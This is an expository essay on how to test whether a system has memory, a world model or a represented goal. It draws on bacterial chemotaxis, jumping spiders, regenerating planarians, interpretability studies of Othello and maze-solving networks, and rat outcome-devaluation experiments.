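If the concentration jumps and stays high, activity falls below a₀, so dm/dt becomes positive and methylation increases. The added methyl groups raise the activity until a = a₀, the only value at which m stops changing. After a drop in concentration, the same steps run in reverse. The background concentration determines how much methylation the cell needs but doesn't affect the final activity, as long as the receptors still have methylation sites to fill or empty.

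The methylation level therefore records the recent background concentration. Within the working range, the effect of binding grows with the logarithm of the concentration, so each doubling adds about the same amount of methylation. Because methylation lags behind changes in concentration, the activity at any moment reflects the difference between the current concentration and that of a short time ago.

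The same equation explains how the cell keeps climbing. If the logarithm of the concentration rises steadily, m must grow at some constant rate r to keep up. Then k(a₀ − a) = r, which gives

a = a₀ − r/k.

Activity stays slightly below its resting value, and tumbling stays suppressed, for as long as the rise continues. Jiang and colleagues found this constant shift when they simulated populations of about 1,000 cells in exponential gradients. The cells drifted up the gradient at a constant average speed until their methylation neared its maximum. In linear gradients, where each further step is a smaller proportional increase, activity gradually returned toward a₀ and the drift slowed.

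### Integral feedback

Integrating the equation for m gives

m(t) = m(0) + k∫(a₀ − a)dt.

Methylation is thus a running total of past errors. Engineers call control based on such a total "integral feedback". A heater whose output is proportional to the current error cannot hold a room exactly at its set point on a cold day, because zero error would mean zero heat. A heater controlled by the accumulated error can hold the set point, because the total stays constant when the error is zero, which keeps the heat on.

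*Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) argues that a cell needs some form of integral control for its activity to return exactly to its old level despite variation in its own proteins. *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter of the online textbook Biocircuits, describes a case without such control. If CheB removed methyl groups from inactive receptors as well as active ones, exact adaptation would require precisely tuned amounts of the enzymes, and a different concentration of attractant would upset the tuning.

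The chapter also reproduces data from a 1999 experiment by Uri Alon and colleagues, who varied the amount of CheR in living cells and added a saturating dose of attractant. As CheR rose from 0.4 to 5.7 times the normal amount, the time to adapt fell from 22 minutes to one, and the steady tumbling frequency rose from 0.19 to 0.65 per second. But the ratio between the frequencies before and after the dose stayed between 0.82 and 1.16. This matches the equation, in which more CheR raises both k and a₀ but activity still returns to a₀.

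The equation is still an approximation. Perfect adaptation requires the methylation rate to depend on activity alone, but *Tethered particle motion of the adaptation enzyme CheR in bacterial chemotaxis* reports that in a strain with only one type of receptor, the rate fell sharply as the methylation level rose.

*E. coli* has memory but makes little use of it. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes integral feedback as a differentiator combined with a filter, which measures a rate of change and smooths out rapid noise. A fixed rule converts the result into a probability of tumbling. Each tumble points the cell in a random direction, and the cell never compares directions before swimming in one.

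### *Stentor* and slime moulds

When *Stentor* is irritated repeatedly, its milder responses tend to come first, and this is the evidence that it has memory. Of the 44 cells that detached, 30 had earlier bent or changed the beat of their cilia. If the response changes while the irritation stays the same, something in the cell must have changed too.

But the irritation may have changed from pulse to pulse. The sodium azide in the bead solution is toxic, and Dexter and colleagues acknowledge that the cells may have been reacting to its accumulation over several pulses. A memoryless cell that responds differently to each concentration of azide could produce the same sequence. Dexter and colleagues also timed the pulses by watching each cell, so the cells did not all have the same history of stimulation.

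The even odds of detaching after each contraction show no sign of memory. Dexter and colleagues inferred these odds from the proportion of cells still attached after k contractions, which closely fits (1 − p)ᵏ with p = 0.50. If a cell kept count of its contractions, it would probably become more likely to detach as the count rose. But the curve describes the population, and individual cells may differ. One cell contracted 20 times after a single pulse without detaching, which would happen about once in a million tries if the odds were even each time.

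The slime mould *Physarum*, a single giant cell with many nuclei, is better known for finding short paths through mazes, but it shows clearer signs of memory in experiments where it has to cross a bridge containing quinine or caffeine to reach food. It hesitates at first, but over several days it learns to cross readily. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* notes that slime moulds can pass on a learned response by fusing, which suggests that the memory is stored in something material inside the cell.

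*Physarum* also stores information outside its body. It leaves a trail of slime as it crawls and tends to avoid ground that already has slime on it, so it rarely explores the same place twice. In 2012 Chris Reid and colleagues put slime moulds in a U-shaped trap with food beyond it. Fewer slime moulds reached the food when the researchers first coated the surface with slime, which hid each slime mould's own trail.

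The rule "avoid slime" depends only on the present stimulus, so a slime mould can follow it without any internal state. Its behaviour still depends on where it has been, because it leaves slime on the ground as it moves. A test for memory therefore has to specify where the system ends, and an experimenter has to clean or replace the surroundings before concluding that the memory is internal.

### The internal model principle

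The internal model principle in control theory explains why a controller like the bacterium's needs internal state. According to the principle, a system that cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain a part that can generate those disturbances itself. When control succeeds, the error is zero and carries no information about the disturbance, but the controller must keep producing a signal that cancels it, so it has to generate that signal from its internal state.

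Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, proves one version of the principle. The required part depends on the disturbance u:

- A constant disturbance satisfies du/dt = 0. An integrator can generate it, because it holds its value when its input is zero. Methylation does this in *E. coli*, and Sontag finds an integrator in a published model of the bacterium.
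- A regular oscillation satisfies d²u/dt² = −ω²u, where ω sets its frequency. The controller needs an oscillator with the same frequency. Sontag mentions circadian clocks as possible internal models of day and night.
- A steady rise satisfies d²u/dt² = 0, and generating it takes two integrators in a row. A bacterium with only one cannot cancel a steady rise, which is why the shift of r/k remains and the cell goes on climbing.

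The principle needs a further condition, because a system whose output is always zero cancels every disturbance without containing a model of any of them. Sontag excludes such systems by requiring that sudden changes in the input show up in the output. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham, who proved the best-known version in the 1970s, instead required that control keep working when the thing being controlled is altered.

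"Model" has a thin meaning here. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, define it for systems without inputs as a map μ from the states of the world to the states of the model. The map must cover every state of the model and satisfy

μ(next state of the world) = next state of the model, starting from μ(current state).

A 12-hour clock models the 24-hour day in this sense. At 15:00 its hour hand points to 3, and an hour later it points to 4, so its state still matches the time of day. The clock tracks the day but does not evaluate possible actions.

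Baltieri and colleagues also prove that a system with such a model can be interpreted as a Bayesian reasoner that holds beliefs about a hidden state and updates them. But this interpretation is nearly trivial, because the way the beliefs change over time doesn't depend on what the system observes. The principle explains why good control can require internal structure, but a controller can have all of that structure without predicting the results of different actions, let alone choosing among them.

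### Networks that carry information forward

In a feedforward network, activations pass from input to output through the layers, and none are kept for the next time step. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back to itself at the next step, so it has a state s of the kind defined above. To test whether the network uses that state, one can present the same observation after different histories or erase the state mid-task, as researchers have done with a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

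A feedforward network can also respond to the past if its input includes a record of earlier observations. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, receive the preceding text as input. They can therefore use information about the past without storing it internally, much as *Physarum* uses its slime trail.

A network's state can contain more than a lagging average. Suppose an exit is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and an agent passes a series of signs, each of which independently points the correct way four times out of five. After one sign pointing left, the probability that the exit is on the left is 80%. After two it is

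0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94%,

and after one sign each way it is back to 50%. The agent does not need to remember the signs themselves. If p is the probability of "left", each left-pointing sign adds ln 4 to ln(p/(1 − p)) and each right-pointing sign subtracts ln 4, so one running total is enough. A set of probabilities like this, covering the possible hidden states of the world, is called a belief state. Unlike the beliefs in the result of Baltieri and colleagues, it changes with the evidence.

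Training can produce belief states that no one programmed. In 2020 Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues at DeepMind trained recurrent agents on varied prediction and gambling tasks, then compared them with agents designed to update probabilities optimally. The two kinds of agent behaved almost identically and had similar internal structure. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers to predict sequences from simple random processes and recovered the belief states from the activations with a linear map.

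An agent can track probabilities well without doing any search. It can keep a running total of the evidence from the signs it passes and turn left whenever the total is above zero. This belief state makes the fixed rule work better, but the agent never compares the consequences of turning left and turning right.

### Foraging agents

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) looked for memory and planning in recurrent agents trained to survive in a simulated world, ForageWorld. Each arena is a new grid of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to eat cows, drink from lakes, sleep and avoid predators. At each step it earns 0.5 points if its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and loses 0.2 for each one below half. The agents are model-free, meaning their designers gave them no component for predicting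 how the world responds to their actions.

The trained agents explored a new arena in widening loops and then returned to food patches by direct routes. The weights were frozen during these tests, so the agents could not have learned the arena by further training. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues replaced the recurrent core with a feedforward one, the agents often got trapped in small loops and died much sooner. This is good evidence that the task requires memory and that the recurrent agents had it.

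Across 7,978 choices of which patch to revisit, agents favoured patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, and they tended to avoid those where they had met predators. So information about past visits affected later choices, although the statistical model accounted for only a modest part of the variation (pseudo-R² = 0.12). A fixed rule that weighted remembered features could produce the same preferences.

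Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders to estimate the agent's past and future positions from its 512 recurrent activations. The decoders did better than chance for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. The researchers interpret the result for future positions as a sign of long-range planning.

A simpler explanation is that an agent's current location helps to predict where it will be in 50 steps, even if the agent has not planned its route. An agent at the edge of the arena can only stay there or turn back, and these agents often returned to their starting point. The decoders could read positions relative to the starting point but not relative to the agent itself, as one would expect if the network stored the agent's current location rather than an intended route.

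The location signal also depended heavily on an extra training task, in which the network had to report its position relative to where it started. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this task, decoding fell to chance. Performance dropped in large arenas, but the agents' movements looked much the same. The planning-like behaviour therefore did not require a decodable map of past and future positions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also did not alter the activations to see whether the agent would head somewhere else, so the decoding does not show that information about future positions guided its actions.

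### Search without memory

A network can search without carrying any memory from one move to the next, unlike *E. coli*, which has memory but doesn't search. For example, a deep feedforward network could receive the whole of a 100-square maze as input before every move. Its first layer marks the exit with a 0, the second marks the squares one step away with a 1, the third marks those two steps away with a 2, and so on. No shortest path in the maze can be longer than 99 steps, so 100 layers are enough to number every square that connects to the exit. A final stage compares the numbers on the squares next to the agent and moves it to the square with the lowest number.

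This network evaluates alternative moves against a represented objective, distance to the exit, and acts on the result. Unlike a stored list of moves, this procedure also works when the walls are rearranged. But the network fails the memory test because the same view of the maze always leads to the same move, whatever happened before.

The numbers passing from layer to layer hold intermediate results, but they last only until the network has chosen its move, so they should not count as memory under this criterion. If they did, every multilayer network would have memory, including one that only labels pictures, and the criterion would no longer distinguish between them.

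Whether a system needs memory depends largely on how much of the world it can observe. In ForageWorld, a food patch outside the agent's view is missing from its input, and adding layers to the network cannot recover it. A chess position contains nearly everything a player needs to choose a move, so researchers can look for planning even in purely feedforward chess networks.

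## Models of the world and representations of the goal

To choose a move by looking ahead, a system has to predict what each move would lead to, and it needs something to judge the predictions by. One such method picks, in state s, the action a that makes

d(M(s, a), g)

as small as possible. M(s, a) is the state that the action would lead to, g is the state aimed at, and d measures how far apart the two are. M is a world model, and g is a represented goal.

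A system can have a model of the world (M) without a representation of a goal (g), or the reverse. A weather simulation has an elaborate M but no g, while a thermostat has a g, its set point, but no M, because it predicts nothing. People who ask whether an animal or a network "has representations" often conflate the two, although evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Decoupled representation

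In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny sorted animals by how they use information. The simplest use a detection system, in which one cue triggers one response. For example, a cockroach runs when it feels the puff of air from a striking toad. Other animals track the same thing by several cues and can still recognize it when one cue is missing. Sterelny reserved the term "decoupled representation" for an internal state that stands for something in the world but isn't tied to any particular response. An animal can use such a state for several purposes, even when it cannot sense the thing itself. A rat that knows where the water is can go there when thirsty, or stay away after seeing a cat there.

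Sterelny treated motivation as a separate matter. An animal might have decoupled representations of its surroundings but no represented goals, and act on simple drives such as thirst.

By this standard, the methylation level in *E. coli* is not decoupled. It represents the recent concentration of attractant, but it only adjusts how often the cell tumbles.

Andrew Corcoran and colleagues set a higher standard in 2020. According to Gough's *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive* (2023), they hold that a true cognizer can disengage from its present surroundings and reason about counterfactual situations. Decoupled representations make this possible, and a layered model of the environment supports it. In terms of the formula, the system must be able to compute M(s, a) for actions it has not taken.

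Matthew Sims and Julian Kiverstein replied in 2021 that this is too strict. Both sides work within the free-energy framework, which describes organisms as acting to keep surprise low. Sims and Kiverstein propose that a system is cognitive if it selects courses of action that minimize its expected future surprise, and they argue that even *E. coli* does this when it prepares for a change before it happens. They also object that Corcoran's sharp boundary would exclude organisms that plainly learn and remember.

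Their criterion covers nearly all living things, partly because it does not require an organism to represent the courses of action it selects among. In their interpretation, a bacterium "embodies" a model of its surroundings by being well fitted to them. The criterion cannot separate reactive control from internal optimization, whatever its merits as a definition of cognition, because it counts a bacterium as selecting a course of action even if nothing inside the cell compares alternatives.

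Sims's *A Continuum of Intentionality* offers a compromise in reply to the philosopher Fred Adams, who counts a process as cognitive only if it uses representations with conceptual content. Sims accepts that cognition requires intentionality, the property of being about something, but he puts it on a scale. The scale runs from internal processes that drive an organism toward some sensory states and away from others, at the weak end, to concepts that a thinker can use offline, when the things they stand for are absent. Bacteria and people are both cognitive on this view, with bacteria nearer the weak end.

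Gough points out that neither side of the dispute denies that the other's favoured capacity exists, and that calling one of them "cognition" doesn't explain how it arises. This seems right, and it means that even people who reject Corcoran's criterion as a definition can find it useful to ask whether a system can evaluate situations it is not in.

The philosopher Jonny Lee takes a similar approach to plants in *What is cognitive about ‘plant cognition’?*. Sceptics say that plants lack the representations that make a process cognitive, and some defenders reply that cognition does not need representations. Lee expects that argument to end in stalemate and proposes investigating piecemeal which features associated with cognition plants have, and to what extent.

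One of Lee's examples shows why it helps to consider the features separately. The leaves of *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow, follow the sun by day. At night they turn to face where the sun will rise, and they keep doing this for several days without any sun to follow. Paco Calvo and Fred Keijzer interpret this as an offline response, and the plant's internal state does stand for something the plant cannot sense at the time. But as far as the experiment shows, that state only turns the leaves, and a daily clock and a stored direction would be enough to do that. The mallow therefore meets half of the definition of a decoupled representation. It would meet the other half if the stored direction also guided something else, such as where the plant grew new leaves.

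### The detours of *Portia*

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. A *Portia* looks over the terrain, then often takes a detour that may lead it away from its prey and out of sight of it. Okasha uses this behavior as a warning against anthropomorphism. He follows the psychologist Louise Barrett, who argued in 2011 that the spider does not plan. On her account, it moves at each moment according to a rule of thumb based on whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view, and following this rule happens to produce an efficient route.

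Later experiments by Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson make this account hard to keep. In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (Cross and Jackson, 2016), each spider started on top of a tower surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid. From there it could see two walkways, one leading to dead prey and the other to pieces of leaf. After leaving the tower, it could no longer see any prey, and sometimes it had to pass the wrong walkway to reach the right one. All 15 species tested chose correctly more often than not. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) gives the totals as 251 right choices and 15 wrong ones. Each spider had a single trial and no training, so none could have learned the answer by trial and error.

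A later paper by Cross and Jackson, *Portia’s capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, tested whether *Portia* takes a detour only when it needs one. They again put each spider on a tower, but this time with one long walkway. In half of the trials with prey, a causeway also led straight across the water. Some spiders saw prey from the tower and others saw pieces of dead leaf. Once a spider had climbed down, a wall hid what it had seen. The spider could then go to the front edge, where the causeway began if there was one, go to the start of the walkway, or leave over a low wall at the back.

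| Seen from the tower | Causeway | Went to the front edge | Went to the walkway | Left over the back wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey | Present | 49 | 11 | 9 |
| Prey | Absent | 22 | 38 | 12 |
| Leaves | Present | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Leaves | Absent | 4 | 0 | 21 |

The edges and lines of the apparatus were the same whether the spider had seen prey or leaves, yet no spider took the walkway after seeing leaves. A rule based only on the lines in view cannot produce that difference. After leaving the tower, the spiders must have retained at least the information that there was prey and which direction to set off in. Cross and Jackson explicitly reject Barrett's reading, and on this point the evidence favours theirs.

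They also conclude that *Portia* works out a plan before it acts, but the experiment does not settle this. While still on the tower, a spider could use a visual rule, tracing an unbroken path back from the prey with its eyes, and then remember only where that path begins. This would require memory, but not the ability to predict the results of taking different routes. Of the 38 spiders that chose the walkway when there was no causeway, only 12 reached the far end within 45 minutes without turning back, compared with 41 of the 49 that set out for the causeway. This is somewhat more consistent with remembering only the first stage of a route than with remembering all of it, though a long walk with no prey in sight might also discourage a spider that plans. About a third of the spiders that needed the detour went to the front edge, where there was only water.

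Other experiments show more about what the memory contains. Cross and colleagues describe a test in which a shutter hid the prey for 90 seconds as a spider was preparing to attack. Fewer spiders attacked if the shutter then rose on prey of a different species or colour, but turning the same prey to face another way made no difference. In a second test, the number of prey changed while the spider was on a detour and couldn't see them. Spiders were less likely to finish the detour when the number had changed between one and two or between two and three, in either direction, but a change between three and four or three and six had no detectable effect. The gap between the two views could be as long as 21 minutes.

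*Portia* therefore stores the kind of prey it saw and the number, up to about three, and this information affects whether it attacks and whether it completes a route. This is a decoupled representation in a modest sense, because both responses belong to hunting. Cross and Jackson carried out most of this work, and it would be more convincing if other laboratories had repeated it.

None of these tests separates a model of the world from a represented goal, because the spider remembered the same prey it was hunting. *Odour priming of a mosquito-specialist predator's vision-based detouring decisions* (Cross and Jackson, 2021) comes closer to separating them. It reports that *Evarcha culicivora*, a jumping spider that specializes in blood-carrying mosquitoes, chooses its detour partly by whether the path leads to its preferred prey. The spider could represent the preferred prey as a goal, or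 it could be more strongly drawn to the place where it last saw that prey.

### Set points and represented goals

Okasha considers what all the processes that biologists call goal-directed might have in common, from a salmon's migration to the control of body temperature. He thinks their outward behaviour is too varied to unite them, and that the best hope is that each involves an inner state that represents the end state and helps cause the process. This inner state need not be conscious. For example, a system might compare its actual state with a representation of the goal and change its actual state to match. The proposal also covers processes whose goal no longer exists, such as a salmon's migration to a stream that has dried up.

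Okasha admits that the proposal that goal-directed processes share an inner state representing the goal may not cover every case. It would include a tadpole's growth into a frog only if something in the tadpole, presumably its genome, represents the frog. Ernest Nagel saw no useful sense in which a tadpole's genes resemble a desire or a belief. Some philosophers have argued that genes represent traits, but this is more controversial than the claim that brains represent the world. If no such inner state unites the cases, Okasha would conclude that goal-directed processes are not a natural kind.

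A thermostat with a dial also passes Okasha's test, with the dial's position as the represented goal. This is not a problem for an account meant to include artefacts, but it shows that a system can have a represented goal in this sense without being an optimizer. It helps to ask two further questions about the state that encodes the goal.

One criterion for whether a system represents its set point is whether the set point is stored in a separate part that could be changed by itself. In *E. coli*, no part of the cell stores a₀, the resting level of receptor activity. It depends on the rates of two enzymes, so raising it by adding more of one of them, CheR, also makes the cell adapt faster. The bacterium therefore has a set point but does not represent it. A thermostat with a dial does represent its set point, because turning the dial changes the set point and leaves the rest of the thermostat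 as it was.

Systems also differ in what they do with a goal once it has changed. Turning a thermostat from 20 to 25 °C changes its goal g but not its rule. It still subtracts the room temperature from g and heats if the result is positive. Suppose instead that a robot stores the location of a charging point as its goal g and has a map M of the building. If someone changes the stored location from the kitchen to the attic, the robot has to find a different route, perhaps one it has never used. It can do so because it uses g together with M.

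### Changing the form a worm regrows

Michael Levin has argued for years that growing tissue has goals. A salamander regrows a lost limb from wherever it was cut and stops when the limb is complete, which Levin calls anatomical homeostasis (*Bioelectric networks*, 2023). *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) describes a tadpole whose eyes and jaws experimenters have put in the wrong places. The organs move along paths they would never normally take and stop when the face is roughly that of a normal frog.

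Levin's best-known evidence comes from planarians, which can regrow a whole body from a fragment. Their cells exchange electrical signals through gap junctions, channels that directly connect neighboring cells. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes an experiment by Oviedo and colleagues, who briefly blocked these channels in fragments of *Dugesia japonica*. The fragments grew into worms with a head at each end. When the researchers cut those worms again in plain water, long after the drug had left the tissue, the pieces regrew two heads, and so did later generations of fragments.

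*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes a similar memory in deer. A wound to an antler can make an extra tine grow at the same spot in later years, after the old antlers have fallen off. Levin interprets such cases as the rewriting of a "target morphology", the form that the cells work to build and repair.

A critic can answer that the drug has only changed a set point. Levin would agree, because he defines a goal as control engineers do, as the state that a feedback system works toward. They disagree about whether a set point is enough to count as a goal, and the experiment cannot settle that. A narrower question is whether the worm has a separate, rewritable record of its form at all. A light switch also stays where a finger leaves it, without comparing its position with a stored goal. A tissue with two stable electrical patterns, one leading to one head and the other to two,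 could behave the same way.

Further experiments give some support to each side. In 2017 Fallon Durant and colleagues, working with Levin, found that only about a quarter of the treated worms grew two heads, and most of the rest looked normal. But when they cut the normal-looking worms again in plain water, about a quarter of those grew two heads. A normal-looking worm can carry an altered state that has no visible effect until the worm is cut. In that respect it resembles a thermostat whose dial was turned while the heating was off.

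But if the drug had written "two heads" into a record that the cells use, most fragments should have followed it. A steady quarter looks more like a system poised between two outcomes. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports a similar result in another planarian, *Girardia dorotocephala*. After brief exposure to the blocker octanol, decapitated worms with unaltered genes regrew heads shaped like those of three other species, with chance determining which shape each worm got. The experimenters could disrupt the tissue's usual outcome but could not choose the new one, as they could have if they were setting a dial.

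Even a fully writable target would supply only g. These experiments do not show that the tissue predicts the forms that different patterns of growth would produce and selects among them.

### The Othello network

Researchers can look for the same two kinds of representation in neural networks, where they can read and change every activation. In a well-known early case, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on the board game Othello in 2022. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. The network received only the names of the squares played, in order, with no rules or description of the board, and learned to predict the next move. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only about once in 10,000 times.

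The network could in principle have done this by memorizing which sequences go together, so Li and colleagues tried to read the board from its activations. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about a quarter for probes trained on the same network with random weights.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the activations until the probe reported a different colour for one disc, then checked the network's predictions. The network now predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no sequence of legal moves could produce that board. Over 1,000 such tests, the average number of errors in the predicted set of moves fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it.

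The network therefore uses a representation of the board. The board itself is never in the input, and one square's colour can affect whether several different moves are legal, so the representation is at least partly decoupled. Li's linear probes had done badly with the categories "black" and "white", but in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked well with "mine" and "yours". Adding a simple vector to the activations was then enough to flip a disc in the network's representation. Researchers have since decoded much larger structures, including maps of the world in a language model.

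### The maze network

Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied goals more directly in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Their network moved a mouse through mazes to find cheese, given an image of the whole maze before each move. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, so the network had learned at least two targets that were indistinguishable during training.

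A layer partway through the network has 128 channels, each a grid of activations corresponding roughly to areas of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. When they manually raised these channels' activations elsewhere in the grid, the mouse often went to the corresponding place, although there was no cheese. This gave them only partial control. It worked best for places near the route to the top right corner, and other parts of the network also carried information about the cheese.

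Mini and colleagues call these "retargetable" goal representations, but they edited the network's information about where the cheese was. A false smell of food can likewise draw a rat to a corner without changing what the rat wants. Editing the goal would mean making the mouse seek something else, such as the exit or a key, while the network still registered the cheese correctly. The goal and the information may not be separable in this network, since a channel that marks a place and draws the mouse toward it acts as both belief and desire. Sterelny's definition excludes such close coupling.

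Steering by these channels also does not show that the mouse plans. Whether it went for the cheese depended partly on the straight-line distance to it, even after controlling for the length of the path through the maze. A planner that compared routes would have no reason to use the straight-line distance. Later work on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, found channels that represent intended moves as well as target locations, which is stronger evidence of planning.

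### A theorem about general agents

Each of these studies concerns a single network. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Jonathan Richens and colleagues, 2025) proves, for agents in general, that one able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The proof rests on three premises.

- The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can fully observe, and the agent has at least two actions. The probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes, and no state is permanently cut off from the others.
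- The agent accepts goals as instructions. A goal is a sequence of up to n conditions, such as "reach this state next" or "eventually take that action there", or a choice between several such sequences.
- The agent is competent at all of these goals. For each one, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have, so δ = 0 means that it is perfect.

If n is greater than 1, someone who can see only what the agent does can estimate every P with an error of at most

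√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, a researcher offers the agent bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time, but the researcher doesn't know this. The researcher gives the agent a goal with two alternatives: press the blue button and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pulls, or press the red button and then have it open more than k times. A good agent presses the button for whichever alternative is more likely. It presses red when k is 30 and continues to do so as the researcher raises k to 69, then switches to blue at 70, which reveals the probability. The researcher can recover the rest of the model with similar bets for other actions and states.

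The limit on the error depends heavily on the length of the goals. For a perfect agent and P = 0.7, the error is at most √(0.42/200), or about 0.05, when the goals have depth 201. At depth 3, the limit is about 0.46, which gives hardly any information about P. An agent that pursues only goals of depth 1 can do without a world model because it only has to get the next step right, and Richens and colleagues prove that its behaviour need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities.

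The third premise is very hard to meet, because the agent must do well on every goal up to depth n, including odd ones like the bet about the door. The theorem does not apply to a moth, or to a network that has learned to do one thing. Its conclusion may hold under weaker conditions than the proof requires, since Richens and colleagues also recovered fairly accurate probabilities from simulated agents that failed badly at some of the goals. But the premise of full observation excludes most animals and robots.

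"Contain" also means only that an outsider can work out the probabilities from the policy. A stored list like the one for the 100-square maze, but covering every situation and every goal, would satisfy all three premises, and a researcher could extract the probabilities by looking up the right entries, even though no part of the list would predict anything. If a trained network meets the premises, its weights must hold the same information in some form, but the theorem cannot establish whether the network uses it to make predictions. The theorem also has no bearing on whether the agent has goals of its own, because the goals come from outside.

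### Decoding a state and changing it

The Othello and maze studies suggest that both criteria can be tested by decoding the state, changing it, and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. The two criteria require different changes in behaviour.

To test for a world model, a researcher trains a probe to read a fact from the network's activations, such as whether a door is open. The researcher then edits the activations so that the probe's output changes to "closed", and checks whether all the network's relevant behavior changes to suit a closed door. The network should take another route to the exit and, if it has a key, perhaps use it. If only one response changes, the edited activations may do no more than trigger that response.

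To test whether a network represents a goal, the researcher changes the part that encodes the target and leaves the network's information about its surroundings unchanged. The network should then head for the new target from many starting points, including some where the direct path is blocked and it must first move away from the target. In both tests, if changes of the same size in random directions have the same effect, the researcher may only have disrupted the network.

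A network can pass the first test without being an optimizer, and the Othello network is an example. Suppose it is given a game that has reached a position with eight legal moves, one of which would win. The games it was trained on were random, so the best prediction gives all eight moves equal probability, including the winning one. If a researcher feeds it each of the eight moves separately, a probe can read off the board that would result. The network therefore has the model of the game that a player would need to look ahead, but it does not look ahead itself, and if it did, it would have no basis for ranking one board above another.

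A programmer could turn the network into an optimizer by adding a few lines of code that try each legal move, read the resulting board with the probe, count the discs and play the move with the highest count. The combined system would have an objective and would search for moves that serve it, but the objective and the search would both be in the added code, and the network's model of the board would not change.

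## Whether behaviour changes when the outcome loses its value

Experimenters can change how much a goal is worth to a rat and see whether the rat's actions change to match, even though they can't edit its representation of the goal the way researchers edit a network's activations. Psychologists who study animal learning have run such tests for decades, so this criterion has a standard experiment.

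### Dickinson's two conditions

A rat might press a lever because it wants food and has learned that pressing produces it, or out of habit, because pressing was rewarded in the past. Habits follow what the psychologist Edward Thorndike called the law of effect. A reward that follows an action strengthens the connection between that action and the stimuli present at the time, and those stimuli later trigger the action. The connection contains no information about the food, even though the food strengthened it during training.

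The psychologist Anthony Dickinson calls an action goal-directed only if two representations together produce it and make it a rational way to get the outcome. One represents the causal link between the action and the outcome, and the other represents the outcome's current value. The lecture notes *Instrumental Actions*, which quote this definition, compare the first to a belief and the second to a desire.

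A researcher can test each condition separately, by changing only the outcome's value or breaking only the causal link. Neither change should affect a habit at first, because a habit's strength depends only on what happened in the past.

### Devaluing what a lever earns

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe the usual design of an outcome devaluation experiment. A rat learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another. The experimenter then makes one flavour unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness in a different place. Finally, the rat can press the levers again, but neither delivers anything.

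The illness occurs away from the levers, so the rat cannot connect it with pressing. If the illness had only made the rat less eager to eat, the rat would press both levers less. No pellets arrive during the test, so the rat cannot discover then that one lever produces something nasty. A rat that prefers the other lever must have combined two facts it learned separately: which lever gives which flavour, and which flavour is bad.

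Rats pass this test, but only if they have experienced the food's changed value. Carruthers's *On Being Simple Minded* summarizes experiments by Dickinson and Balleine in which rats received an emetic after eating one of two foods. The rats later stopped performing the action that had earned that food, but only if they had encountered the food again between the illness and the test. Similarly, hungry rats did not press more for a food than nearly full rats did unless they had previously eaten it while hungry. Dickinson concluded that rats have basic drives, such as hunger, and represented goals, such as eating a particular food, and must learn how the two are related.

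A negative result is therefore ambiguous. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a researcher who makes rats thirsty instead of hungry and expects this to change how they work for sugar water. If the rats have never drunk sugar water while thirsty, their behaviour stays the same. The researcher might conclude that the rats act from habit, when the experiment has failed to change what they want.

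Akam and colleagues note that long training can also make an action insensitive to devaluation. Researchers commonly interpret this as a shift from goal-directed control to habit. The same rat can press the same lever for different reasons at different times, so the test classifies actions rather than animals.

### A worked example

Suppose that lever A always gives food worth 10 and lever B always gives water worth 5. One agent stores a single number Q for each lever, its cached value. After each press it updates that number by the rule

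Q ← (1 − α)Q + αr,

where r is the worth of what it received and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast it learns. After long training, Q(A) = 10 and Q(B) = 5.

A second agent stores which outcome each lever produces and what each outcome is worth to it now. Before every choice it recomputes

V(lever) = Σ P(outcome | lever) × u(outcome),

where u is the current worth. During training this gives V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 5, so both agents press A.

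Now the food's value falls to 0, and both agents learn this away from the levers. The first agent has not pressed a lever since, so its cached values are still 10 for A and 5 for B, and it presses A. The second agent computes V(A) = 1 × 0 = 0 and V(B) = 1 × 5 = 5, and presses B.

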